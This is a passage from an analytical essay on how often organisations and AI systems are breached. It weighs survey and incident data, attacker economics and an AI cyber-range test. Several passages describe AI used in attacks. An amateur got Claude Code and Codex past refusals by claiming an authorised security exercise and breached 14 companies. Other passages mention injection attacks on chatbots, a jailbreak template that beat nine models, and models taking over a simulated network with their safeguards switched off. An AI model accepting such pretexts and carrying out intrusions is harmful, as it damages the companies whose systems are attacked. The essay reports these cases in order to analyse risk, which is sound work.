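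The survey includes small businesses, whereas many security surveys question only IT managers at larger organisations, and 97% of British businesses with employees have fewer than 50. The sampling error is also small, at most 2.6 percentage points either way for businesses as a whole. The weak point is the response rate, as only 13% of eligible businesses took part, down from 27% in the 2020 survey. The survey also leaves out sole traders and almost all of the public sector except schools, colleges and universities, so its figures don't cover ministries, councils or police forces, the institutions many people would think of first.

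The most quoted figures are that 43% of businesses, and 69% of those with 250 or more staff, had a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. These figures fall quickly as the definition of a breach or attack gets stricter.

| What businesses reported for the past 12 months | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack, including failed attacks | 43% | 69% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% | 48% |
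| A cyber crime other than phishing | 3% | 6% |
| Outsiders getting into files or networks | 1% | 3% |

The 43% appears to be mostly a count of attempts. About half of those businesses (51%) had seen only phishing, meaning fraudulent emails or websites meant to fool their staff, and at least half said their most disruptive breach or attack cost them nothing.

The 19% figure uses a stricter definition but still includes many attempts. DSIT and the Home Office count a phishing email as a crime if somebody responded to it, such as by opening the attachment, or if it targeted the organisation specifically. An email that greeted the electricity company's finance director by name would count even if the director deleted it at once.

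The 3% figure, about 38,000 businesses, comes closest to counting breaches in the sense of unauthorised access or control. It covers ransomware with a ransom demand, deliberate hacking, and viruses and denial-of-service attacks that got past defences, although denial-of-service attacks don't give anyone access. It leaves out break-ins that led to fraud, which the survey counts separately and which also affected 3% of businesses. The two groups may overlap, so together they make up at most about 6% of businesses. The figure also leaves out cases where an employee typed a password into a fake website and nobody saw what the thief did with it.

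The share of large businesses with a non-phishing crime fell from 15% to 6% in a year, but Ipsos interviewed only 155 large businesses, so the 6% represents roughly nine of them. News coverage is a poor guide to how often breaches happen. The fall came in a period when a ransomware attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer cost an estimated £300 million, according to Verizon.

### Why Cyentia's figure is 9.3%

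The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses public records instead of interviews. It covers more than 150,000 incidents that Zywave, which supplies data to insurers, gathered from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. The researchers counted each organisation's incidents in each 12-month period and fitted a statistical model to the counts. By this estimate, a typical firm's chance of at least one significant incident in the next year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024.

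Cyentia's figure is three times the British 3%, even though a confidential interview ought to turn up more incidents than a search of public records. The main reason is that Cyentia counted only the organisations in its own database, all of which have had at least one recorded incident. It did this because nobody knows how many organisations exist in the world.

The database gains about 3,000 incidents a quarter, or 12,000 a year. If each had hit a different British business, that would be less than 1% of Britain's 1.4 million businesses. At one incident per organisation, 12,000 incidents would give a rate of 9.3% in a pool of very roughly 130,000 organisations.

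Cyentia calls its figure an upper bound. It argues that a firm prone to incidents in future has probably had one already, and that the method excludes only some very secure or lucky firms. This is reasonable for a large company planning its security budget, but the method also excludes millions of small firms that are neither very secure nor very lucky, and whose incidents never reached a public record. The rough estimate that 1.9% of firms have an AI system breached each year used the 9.3%, so it is probably too high for firms in general.

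Cyentia also counts accidental leaks, stolen equipment and system failures with no attacker, while the British 3% includes only crimes. But Cyentia's count misses any incident that firms kept quiet about.

The rise since 2008 is partly due to increased disclosure. Cyentia says that new laws requiring firms to announce breaches helped drive the early growth in its records, and that ransomware and the pandemic drove the growth after 2019. The British rate of non-phishing cybercrime was 3% or 4% in each of the last three surveys, but that period is too short to contradict a 16-year trend.

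Cyentia's figures for the largest firms conflict. Its list of key findings gives a 50% fall in the yearly chance of an incident for firms with revenue above $100 billion, but the main text gives a fall of a third. The appendix, which compares firms by size, is safer to use. Firms in the top group are 3.46 times as likely as the typical firm to have an incident in a year, and firms with revenue below $10 million are 0.6 times as likely. Applied to the 9.3%, these multiples give about 32% a year for the largest firms and 6% for the smallest. These estimates are rough because the multiples seem to compare each group with the middle of the six size groups, not with the average firm.

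The risk also varies by industry. Utilities have a 4.5% chance of an incident in a year and manufacturers have an 11.2% chance, so the electricity company with the chatbot would be at less risk than a typical manufacturer.

### Why 22,000 breaches don't give a rate

Verizon's 2026 collection has far more breaches than the British survey could find, but we can't calculate a breach rate from it. Ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches, but Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote one of the report's appendices, warns against the common mistake of thinking this means an organisation has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack.

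Verizon's collection includes a case only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, the record had enough detail, and a contributing organisation had access to the record. It leaves out organisations that had no breach. Verizon calls its data a "sample of convenience" and says that many breaches go unreported or remain unknown to the victim.

For the same reason, a record total doesn't show that breaches are becoming more common. When Verizon recruited new contributors that handle ransom negotiations and payments, its sample of ransoms paid in earlier years tripled or quadrupled, although the actual number paid in those years hadn't changed.

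The number of confirmed breaches also depends on what victims can prove. In Verizon's 2025 report, 82% of incidents involving lost or stolen equipment counted as breaches. In the 2026 report, 17% did (88 of 525). Verizon thinks the share may have fallen because victims could not confirm whether anyone had looked at the data.

### From one year to ten

The saying that nearly every institution has been hacked covers more than one year. If every firm had an independent 9.3% chance each year, the share with at least one incident in ten years would be:

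1 − 0.907¹⁰ ≈ 62%

The estimate was lower in earlier years. If the chance rose steadily from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024, about 65% of these identical firms would have had an incident over the 17 years. Applying 9.3% to every year would wrongly give 81%.

But firms aren't identical. Suppose that a tenth of them are badly protected or unusually attractive to criminals and have a 60% chance of an incident each year, while the other nine-tenths have a 3.67% chance. The average is still 9.3%, but the ten-year result is very different:

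- Almost all of the high-risk firms have an incident, since 1 − 0.4¹⁰ is 99.99%.
- About 31% of the others do, since 1 − 0.9633¹⁰ is 0.31.
- Together that makes 0.1 × 99.99% + 0.9 × 31%, or about 38% of all firms.

The share falls from 62% to 38% because the same firms keep having incidents. A firm's repeat incidents add to the yearly average but not to the number of firms that have ever had an incident.

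The British survey suggests that breaches cluster like this. DSIT and the Home Office estimate that businesses suffered about 70,000 non-phishing crimes, spread over about 38,000 victims, an average of 1.8 each. If the crimes had struck businesses at random, nearly every victim would have had just one. A few businesses that reported very large numbers may account for part of the excess, but they would be repeat victims too.

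The result also changes if we count accounts instead of firms. A company with 1,000 user accounts, each with a 0.5% chance a year of being taken over by an outsider, would have at least one taken over in more than 99% of years (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰).

The 0.5% figure is invented and hard to reconcile with what businesses report. A company with 250 accounts at that risk would have at least one compromised in 71% of years, yet only 3% of large British businesses said that outsiders had got into their files or networks. A 3% rate would fit a risk of about 0.012% per account, roughly a fortieth of the invented figure. Either accounts are compromised much less often than once in 200 years, or large businesses miss most of these cases or don't think them worth mentioning to an interviewer, and probably both.

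### How long intruders stay hidden

The best evidence on late discovery comes from firms that investigate break-ins. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reports in *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days in its 2025 investigations, up from 11 days the year before. The median leaves out intruders who are still hidden, so the typical stay must be longer than 14 days. Mandiant's clients are also not a random sample.

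The organisation itself found the first evidence of the break-in in 52% of the cases. An outsider, such as the police or a security company, alerted it in 34%, and the attackers did in 14%.

These figures don't show that about half of all breaches go unnoticed, because they cover only breaches that someone discovered. Suppose there were 1,000 break-ins in a year. If all 1,000 were discovered, the split between those found by victims and those found by outsiders might be 520 to 480. If only 100 were discovered, it could be 52 to 48. The split would be the same, but no breaches would be undiscovered in the first case and 900 would be in the second.

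The kind of breach is a better clue to whether it goes unnoticed. Attackers told the victim about the breach in 44% of ransomware cases, because they can't collect a ransom until the victim knows its files are locked. Unnoticed breaches must therefore be mostly of other kinds, such as spying, quiet data theft, or use of a company's computers and AI accounts at its expense.

Spies stay much longer. The median stay was 122 days in Mandiant's espionage cases and in cases where North Koreans had got themselves hired as remote IT staff. In cases involving a hidden program called BRICKSTORM, the average was 393 days. Attackers install it on equipment such as the boxes that connect an office network to the internet, which usually can't run the security software that companies put on laptops. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), BRICKSTORM runs in the device's memory and often survives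 a restart and an ordinary clean-up.

Many companies keep their logs for 90 days. If one of them finds an intruder 393 days after the break-in, it deleted the record of the break-in about ten months earlier. It will know it had a breach, but probably not how the intruder got in, and perhaps not what they took.

There is also some evidence of small break-ins that nobody acted on. In 30% of the ransomware cases, the gang got in through an earlier compromise, often by a different group that specialises in gaining initial access. But the median handover between groups took 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Hardly any security team could have reacted in that time, so these cases don't show that companies ignored intruders for months.

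### Breaches that victims keep to themselves

Some breaches are missing from the records because the victim chose not to disclose them. Such a company won't appear in Cyentia's data, and may appear in Verizon's only if it hired one of the contributing investigators or claimed on its insurance. It can still appear in the British survey, because Ipsos promises confidentiality.

Only 40% of affected British businesses reported their worst breach or attack to anybody outside the business, but it would be wrong to divide the public figures by 0.4 to account for unreported breaches. For most of these businesses, the worst event was a phishing email, which there is little reason to report. A company can hardly hide a week-long outage, but it can more easily keep quiet about a stolen customer list that nobody has asked about, and nobody has a good estimate of how often that happens.

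DSIT and the Home Office warn that businesses may give interviewers answers that make them look good, and that those that have had a serious incident may be less willing to take part, though the departments have no direct evidence of either. Small businesses may also be worse at noticing breaches. Only 30% of British businesses of all sizes monitor what their users do, one of the main ways to spot somebody using a stolen password.

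### Passwords for sale

Stolen-data markets can reveal compromises that victims haven't noticed, because a stolen password can be on sale before its owner knows it was taken. Many of these passwords come from infostealers, programs that copy saved logins from a computer.

Verizon compared a list of ransomware victims with records of infostealer infections and leaked passwords. According to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, 73% of the victims had an infection or leak in the year before the attack, and in half of those cases it came within 95 days of the attack. Small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year.

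SpyCloud, which sells a service that looks for stolen passwords, presents these numbers as proof that leaks lead to ransomware. Leaks may well do so, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. If an organisation has seven leaks a year at random times, then on any given date its latest leak will typically be about five weeks old. We should therefore expect a leak shortly before a ransomware attack even if the two were unrelated. To show a connection, researchers would need the same figures for similar organisations that had no ransomware attack.

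The median of seven leaks is more useful for judging how many organisations have lost control of an account. If small organisations lose passwords several times a year, almost every organisation with more than a few staff must have had one stolen at some time. But the organisations in this sample were all ransomware victims, and they may have been more careless than most. A leaked password is also only an exposure until somebody uses it, and 47% of British businesses now require a second proof of identity. Some of the passwords may be for other websites, since people often sign up for those with their work email address.

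### Errors that make breaches look more common

Discussions of breach figures usually assume that the true number must be higher. Some errors push the figures up instead.

In their 2011 paper *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research examined surveys of how much money people lose to online crime. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so equally large errors in the other direction don't cancel out exaggerated answers. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person who wrongly claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. DSIT and the Home Office stopped publishing average costs in this year's survey because a few large answers can dominate the average.

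Surveys can easily overestimate rare events. Suppose 3% of businesses report a serious crime. If one in a hundred businesses that had no such crime misunderstood the question or mistakenly included an incident from 18 months ago, their answers would account for about a third of that 3%. If one in a hundred real victims failed to report a crime, the result would hardly change. Ipsos tries to prevent false reports with follow-up questions that rule out accidents and attacks that software blocked, but it can't check the answers against the businesses' logs.

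The low response rate could make the figure too high or too low. If victims were twice as likely as other businesses to agree to an interview, perhaps because security was on their minds, a reported 3% would mean a true rate of about 1.5%. If they were half as likely, the true rate would be about 5.8%.

Ransomware gangs exaggerate too. They publish the names of their supposed victims, and Verizon found that some of the names were taken from old breaches or other gangs, or were made up. When Verizon compared the lists with payments to the gangs' known accounts, the median gang had received money from only about 9% of the victims it named, whereas about 31% of ransomware victims in Verizon's other data paid. The gap suggests that many of the names are false, but it can't show how many, because gangs often don't name victims who pay quickly. A count of breaches based on these lists will probably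 be too high.

The 90-day limit on logs hides some breaches completely and can make others look bigger than they were. Mandiant points out that a company unable to work out what an intruder took may have to assume, and announce, that all the data was stolen.

### How many breaches would victims have to miss?

Whether the saying is true depends on how many breaches go unnoticed. If 90% of British businesses had a serious breach last year and only 3% noticed one, then 29 of every 30 breached businesses would have noticed nothing.

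Ransomware offers another way to test this, since victims can't overlook it. About 9,000 British businesses, or 0.6% of the total, had a ransomware attack with a ransom demand. If 90% of businesses had been breached, only about one breached business in 140 would have been a ransomware victim. Almost half of the breaches in Verizon's collection involved ransomware. Verizon says ransomware may be overrepresented there, but even if its true share were a tenth as large, about 13% of British businesses would have had a breach in the year. The 0.6% comes from a small number of interviews, so the 13% is a rough limit, but it is far below 90%.

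The saying isn't limited to a single year, though, and over a longer period victims wouldn't have to miss nearly as large a share of breaches. For 90% of equally at-risk businesses to have had a breach within ten years, the yearly rate would have to be about 21%, and victims would have to miss six breaches in seven. Over twenty years, the rate would have to be about 11%, and they would have to miss nearly three in four. Missing that many isn't absurd for small companies that keep few logs. But many businesses haven't existed for twenty years, and if the same ones keep having breaches, the yearly rate would have to be higher.

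The answer therefore depends on which version of the saying we test. The weakest version, reading A, is that an outsider has at some time compromised at least one account or machine. Even at a risk of 0.012% per account a year, which fits what large businesses report, an organisation with 1,000 accounts has a 91% chance of losing at least one in twenty years. With ten accounts, the chance is about 2%. Since 81% of British businesses with employees have fewer than ten, reading A is much less well supported for businesses in general, unless most of them fail to notice when a password is stolen.

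Reading B, that an institution has had a significant breach at some time, is probably true of most very large companies. At 32% a year, 98% of identical firms would have an incident within ten years. That is hard to reconcile with Clarke and Knake's finding that fewer than half of the Fortune 500 had publicly reported a significant incident in a decade. But most of those companies are smaller than the ones in Cyentia's top group, and Cyentia counts accidents and outages that Clarke and Knake may not have thought significant. At this year's 6% rate of serious crimes, about 71% of large British businesses would have one within twenty years, and at last year's 15% rate, 96% would. The 3% rate for British businesses of all sizes gives 46%. These three figures assume that every business is equally at risk, so the real shares are probably lower, but they also leave out crimes that nobody noticed.

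Reading C, that intruders are inside nearly every institution now, is the least plausible. If 9.3% of institutions were broken into each year and each intrusion lasted 122 days, about 3% would have an intruder inside on a given day. If every intrusion lasted 393 days, like the BRICKSTORM cases, the share would be about 10%. For nine in ten institutions to have intruders inside at once, they would need to average about two intrusions of that length each per year, more than twenty times Cyentia's rate. That might be true of a few defence contractors and ministries that several governments want to spy on, but nothing suggests it is true of an ordinary electricity company.

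## Would an attacker find it worthwhile to breach most AI systems?

Records of past breaches cover AI systems poorly, but we can also approach the question with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, their means and aims, and what they could reach. If hardly anyone has both the ability and a reason to break into an electricity company's chatbot, it probably hasn't been breached so far, even if its defences are weak.

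### How capable are the attackers?

RAND, an American research organisation, sorts attackers into five levels by the resources behind a single operation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how an AI company could protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They identified 38 ways of stealing the weights and judged which ones attackers at each level could manage.

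| Level | Comparable to | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One capable person working for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals working for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people working for a year | Up to $10 million |
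| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people working for years | Up to $1 billion |

A government's hackers may work at level 4 against one target and only at level 2 against another. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* still uses these levels, applying them to the theft of research know-how.

Criminals operate at the first three levels. The people who hijacked Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant needed no more than level 1 capabilities, while TeamPCP, the group that tampered with LiteLLM in March, probably operates at level 2 or 3. Most hacktivists seem to operate at level 1 or 2. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations at level 3, alongside the best-known criminal gangs, based on what such organisations could afford, but the extremists in the public record have shown much less skill.

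Anthropic has a similar list for its ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), which sets out how it protects the weights of models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the standard should stop hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It isn't meant to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, or the ten or so other groups with state-level resources that can build attacks on unknown flaws. The division between these two sets of attackers falls roughly between RAND's levels 3 and 4.

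The two lists differ on insiders, whom RAND puts at level 3. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and employees working for a state from the standard's scope. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that widespread misuse through a universal jailbreak was more likely.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but no longer lists required controls for future levels. Instead, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that particular kinds of attacker would fail. For some more dangerous models, Anthropic thinks this would take roughly the security that RAND designed against level-4 attackers.

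Anthropic therefore aims to keep out criminals, hacktivists and extremists, among others, but that goal concerns the theft of weights from one of the most valuable targets in the industry. Access to a model can be much easier to steal. The small group that reached Claude Mythos Preview in April needed only a contractor's login and a good guess at a web address. An electricity company that rents its model has no weights to guard, but it has keys, customer records and a payment function, and few such companies could afford a defence against level 3.

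### Why most weak systems go unharmed

Attackers who can breach a system won't necessarily bother. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) begins with the puzzle that most internet users appeared to come to no harm in a given year, though huge numbers of people neglected even basic security.

Security specialists often compare a set of defences to a chain that fails at its weakest link, because an attacker needs only one way in and the defender has to close them all. Florêncio and Herley think this describes an attacker who has already chosen a victim. Someone who attacks a million people at once spends effort on every attempt, including the failures, so whether the attack is worthwhile depends on the average return. For example, knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million strangers' dogs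 would take far more effort than the information is worth.

For an attacker who wants money, an attempt is worthwhile if

*p* × *G* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain from a success and *C* is the cost of an attempt. Suppose that breaking into a company's chatbot is worth $2,000 to a criminal and that one attempt in 20 succeeds. An attempt is then worth 5% × $2,000, or $100. If it costs $500, the criminal loses $400 on average and won't make it, even though the chatbot is weak and a lucky attempt would bring in $1,500 after costs. If it costs $50, the criminal makes $50 on average and can do the same to every similar chatbot.

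An attacker usually can't tell in advance which targets will be profitable. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that a tenfold fall in the share of profitable targets generally cuts the attacker's return more than tenfold. In the chatbot example, profit also falls faster than the success rate. When each attempt costs $50, the average profit per attempt is $150 if 10% succeed, $50 if 5% do, and nothing if 2.5% do. Owners who secure their systems also protect some who don't, because they make the whole group less attractive to attackers.

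An attacker who puts work into each victim needs richer victims than one who attacks at scale. According to Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, targeted attacks only work if a few targets are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can tell which ones they are.

This helps explain which attacks on AI have become common. A program can test thousands of stolen API keys, and a reseller can use any that work. An injection attack on the electricity company's chatbot has to be tailored to that target. The criminal must discover that the chatbot can pay out credit balances, write a letter that deceives it, and collect the money on a card that won't identify them. Little of that work would help against an airline's chatbot. An injection that works nearly everywhere would be an exception, and the template that beat nine models in the Gray Swan contest came close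 to that.

There are good reasons not to lean on the argument too heavily:

- It explains why so few people appear to be harmed, so it has less to explain if a lot of harm goes unnoticed.
- Attackers can misjudge the odds. A beginner may spend months on attacks that lose money, and the victims will have had a breach all the same.
- Florêncio and Herley were writing mainly about ordinary internet users, and a company can be worth much more. If a ransomware gang expects $1 million from a success, a $500 attempt pays even when only one in 2,000 succeeds.

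### What a break-in costs with AI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doesn't expect AI to change what hostile groups want. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it says AI is highly likely to make these groups faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale. In the formula, this mostly lowers *C*.

The best measurement of the cost comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reported on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network without human help. AISI describes the network, called Zero Energy, as its hardest yet. It belongs to an imaginary company that does secret commercial research, and has separate areas for office work, system administration and research. AISI installed automatic protection on the computers and did not deliberately leave a way in.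 The models started with no login and had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the research area's administrator.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, so the median cost fell by about 60% between releases. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run cost about $50 and that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the network.

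Several things made this easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse such work, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without breaking into an internet-facing computer. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The test ended once a model obtained the administrator's credential, so the models didn't have to steal data or stay hidden.

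The $168 is also only part of the cost. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* explains that the estimates use OpenAI's list prices and leave out the cost of the computers that hosted the network and the system that monitored the models. A criminal wouldn't pay for those, but would have to pay for a way into the network and for turning the access into money.

In other respects the test was harder than reality. Zero Energy had no forgotten accounts or neglected old machines, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that it may be more secure than many live company networks. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, but he doesn't regard the test result as proof that AI can reliably break into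 any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

The formula can be rearranged to give the lowest chance of success at which an attempt still pays, which is *C* ÷ *G*.

| Cost of an attempt | Chance needed for a $2,000 gain | Chance needed for a $1 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 25% | 0.05% |
| $168 | 8.4% | 0.017% |
| $50 | 2.5% | 0.005% |

With the 5% chance in the earlier example, a $168 attempt on a $2,000 target still loses money on average, while a $50 attempt makes some. Cheaper attacks make little difference to a large bank, which was always worth attacking. They matter most to small and medium-sized organisations, which have often been safe because they weren't worth the trouble. These make up most of the organisations that would have to be breached for the claim to be true.

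RAND's scale also fits the test poorly, because it assumes that $1,000 pays for a few days of one person's work. A level-1 attacker with a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards could afford five runs at the median cost. Such copies aren't on sale, but Haigh expects open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, to reach similar ability during 2027.

The rest of the crime has not become easier to the same degree. Somebody still has to sell the stolen data, negotiate the ransom or launder the money, and risk prison. Corem describes the resulting limit when he portrays criminals who can break into more places than they have time to rob. This limit would hold down the number of victims who lose money more than the number who are breached.

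### The amateur and the 14 companies

A case from June 2026 shows what a real attacker with little skill could do. OALABS, a malware research group, obtained the working files of someone who had used Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, to break into at least 14 companies. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) describes more than 1,000 sessions full of vague instructions and typing errors. Claude flagged a breach of its rules nine times and Codex once, fewer than one flag per 100 sessions. The attacker got past the objections by claiming to be running an authorised security exercise.

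The attacker ran the agents on a server that they had already hacked. The server's owner noticed, copied everything in the attacker's folder and passed it on to OALABS. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that the copy of Claude had previously belonged to a software developer. Somebody else may therefore have been paying for it, which would have made each attempt cost the attacker almost nothing. The use of the developer's copy makes this an attack on AI as well as an attack with AI, but the 14 companies lost control of ordinary systems, and the case provides no evidence about their chatbots.

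The logs in OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* are better evidence than a laboratory test that AI can make up for a lack of skill, because they record what the attacker typed and what the agents did. They are poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed, since fourteen successes could come from 28 attempts at a 50% success rate or 280 attempts at 5%. It is also unclear whether the attacks made money. The OALABS sections on making money cover the theft of Bitcoin wallets and research into access brokers, who buy and sell access to hacked systems. Someone still researching how to sell access probably didn't have a steady income from it.

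We know about this attacker only because they chose their server carelessly. More careful attackers would leave no such logs, so nobody can say whether the case is typical.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models and have some advantages over attackers. They can give a model the source code and settings, and the model can work without having to hide. AISI describes a model that found a way for an ordinary user of a shared computing system to reach other users' work and data. The attack took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model found it for under £150. Chichester, an NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, said that government teams are now finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

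When defenders find a flaw in widely used software, one fix can protect everybody who installs it, but attackers can still exploit the flaw on any machine without the fix. The electricity company could buy a test attack for a few hundred dollars and still take months to repair the flaws it revealed, and a small firm with no security staff may never order the test. On this reasoning, AI should help software suppliers most, and large, well-run organisations more than small ones.

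Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, tested this in October 2026. Researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word had leaked early, so attackers had a chance to act before most sites had updated. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

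A flaw in so many websites should be ideal for someone who attacks in bulk, because one working attack could be used on millions of targets. One possible explanation for why few attacks were seen is that defenders acted quickly, and the early closures suggest that large sites took the warning seriously. The flaws may also have been harder to exploit on ordinary sites than on a decoy, and many small websites have nothing worth stealing.

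Five days is too short to settle the matter, though. An attacker who got in before a site updated could have left a back door that would survive the update, and the owner of a small site would be unlikely to notice. The following month was a bad one for AI-assisted attacks in general. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that an "AI-enabled" attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had left some services offline a week later. Neither article connects these attacks to PHP. Reports may also have risen because victims were quicker to suspect AI, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large increase.

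PHP is a fairly encouraging case, but defenders found the flaws first. If criminals had found them first, the public might have learned of the flaws only through break-ins.

### Many breaches at once

The calculation so far treats each AI system as a separate target, but many systems share a gateway, serving software or model provider. A single breach of one of these may give an attacker access to everyone who depends on it. Organisations that would never be worth attacking individually can become victims this way.

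Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 2% chance a year of a breach of their AI system. If the breaches are independent, about 20 companies will have one in a typical year, and almost never fewer than seven or more than 35. If all 1,000 instead use one gateway, which has a 2% chance a year of a compromise that reaches every customer, the average is still 20 a year, but all 1,000 companies are breached together in about two years out of 100 and none are breached in the other years.

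Past breach rates are a poor guide to the second kind of risk. With a 2% chance of an incident each year, the chance of five years without one would be 0.98⁵, or about 90%, and a survey in any of those years would find nothing. The claim that most AI systems have been breached could still become true within a week.

Real software falls somewhere between the two. Companies use different gateways and versions, and some wait before they update. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March and October each stayed on PyPI for less than two hours, which limited how many customers installed them. But codexui-android, the tampered add-on for Codex, went unnoticed for a month, and a popular gateway that leaked keys for that long would expose a far larger share of its users. The attacker would probably have time to exploit only a few of them. The rest would still have lost control of their keys, which counts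 as a breach if the attacker uses them.

### Attackers who don't want money

Herley limits his argument to financially motivated crime. Hacktivists and extremists want publicity or harm, so they may accept a loss on every attack and choose victims that a thief would ignore. The electricity company's chatbot might be worth $2,000 to a criminal and much more to a group that objects to the company's coal-fired power stations.

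The limit on such a group is its budget. Suppose it has $5,000, attacks only this company, and has an independent 5% chance of success with each attempt. At $500 an attempt, it can afford ten tries and has a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰). At $168, it can afford 29 tries and has a 77% chance. At $50, it can afford 100 tries and has a chance of over 99%. Repeated attempts on one system aren't independent, as the Gray Swan tests on Claude Opus 4.5 showed, so the true figures for many tries would be lower. Still, a thief facing the same odds at $500 or $168 an attempt would not have tried at all.

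Easier attacks may therefore matter most to groups that had the motive but lacked the skill, which describes most hacktivists and, as far as anyone knows, most extremists. Each group cares about a limited set of targets, so few would have a grievance against the average company with a chatbot. These groups make a breach more likely for a power company, a defence contractor or an AI developer, but they don't add much to the total number of breaches.
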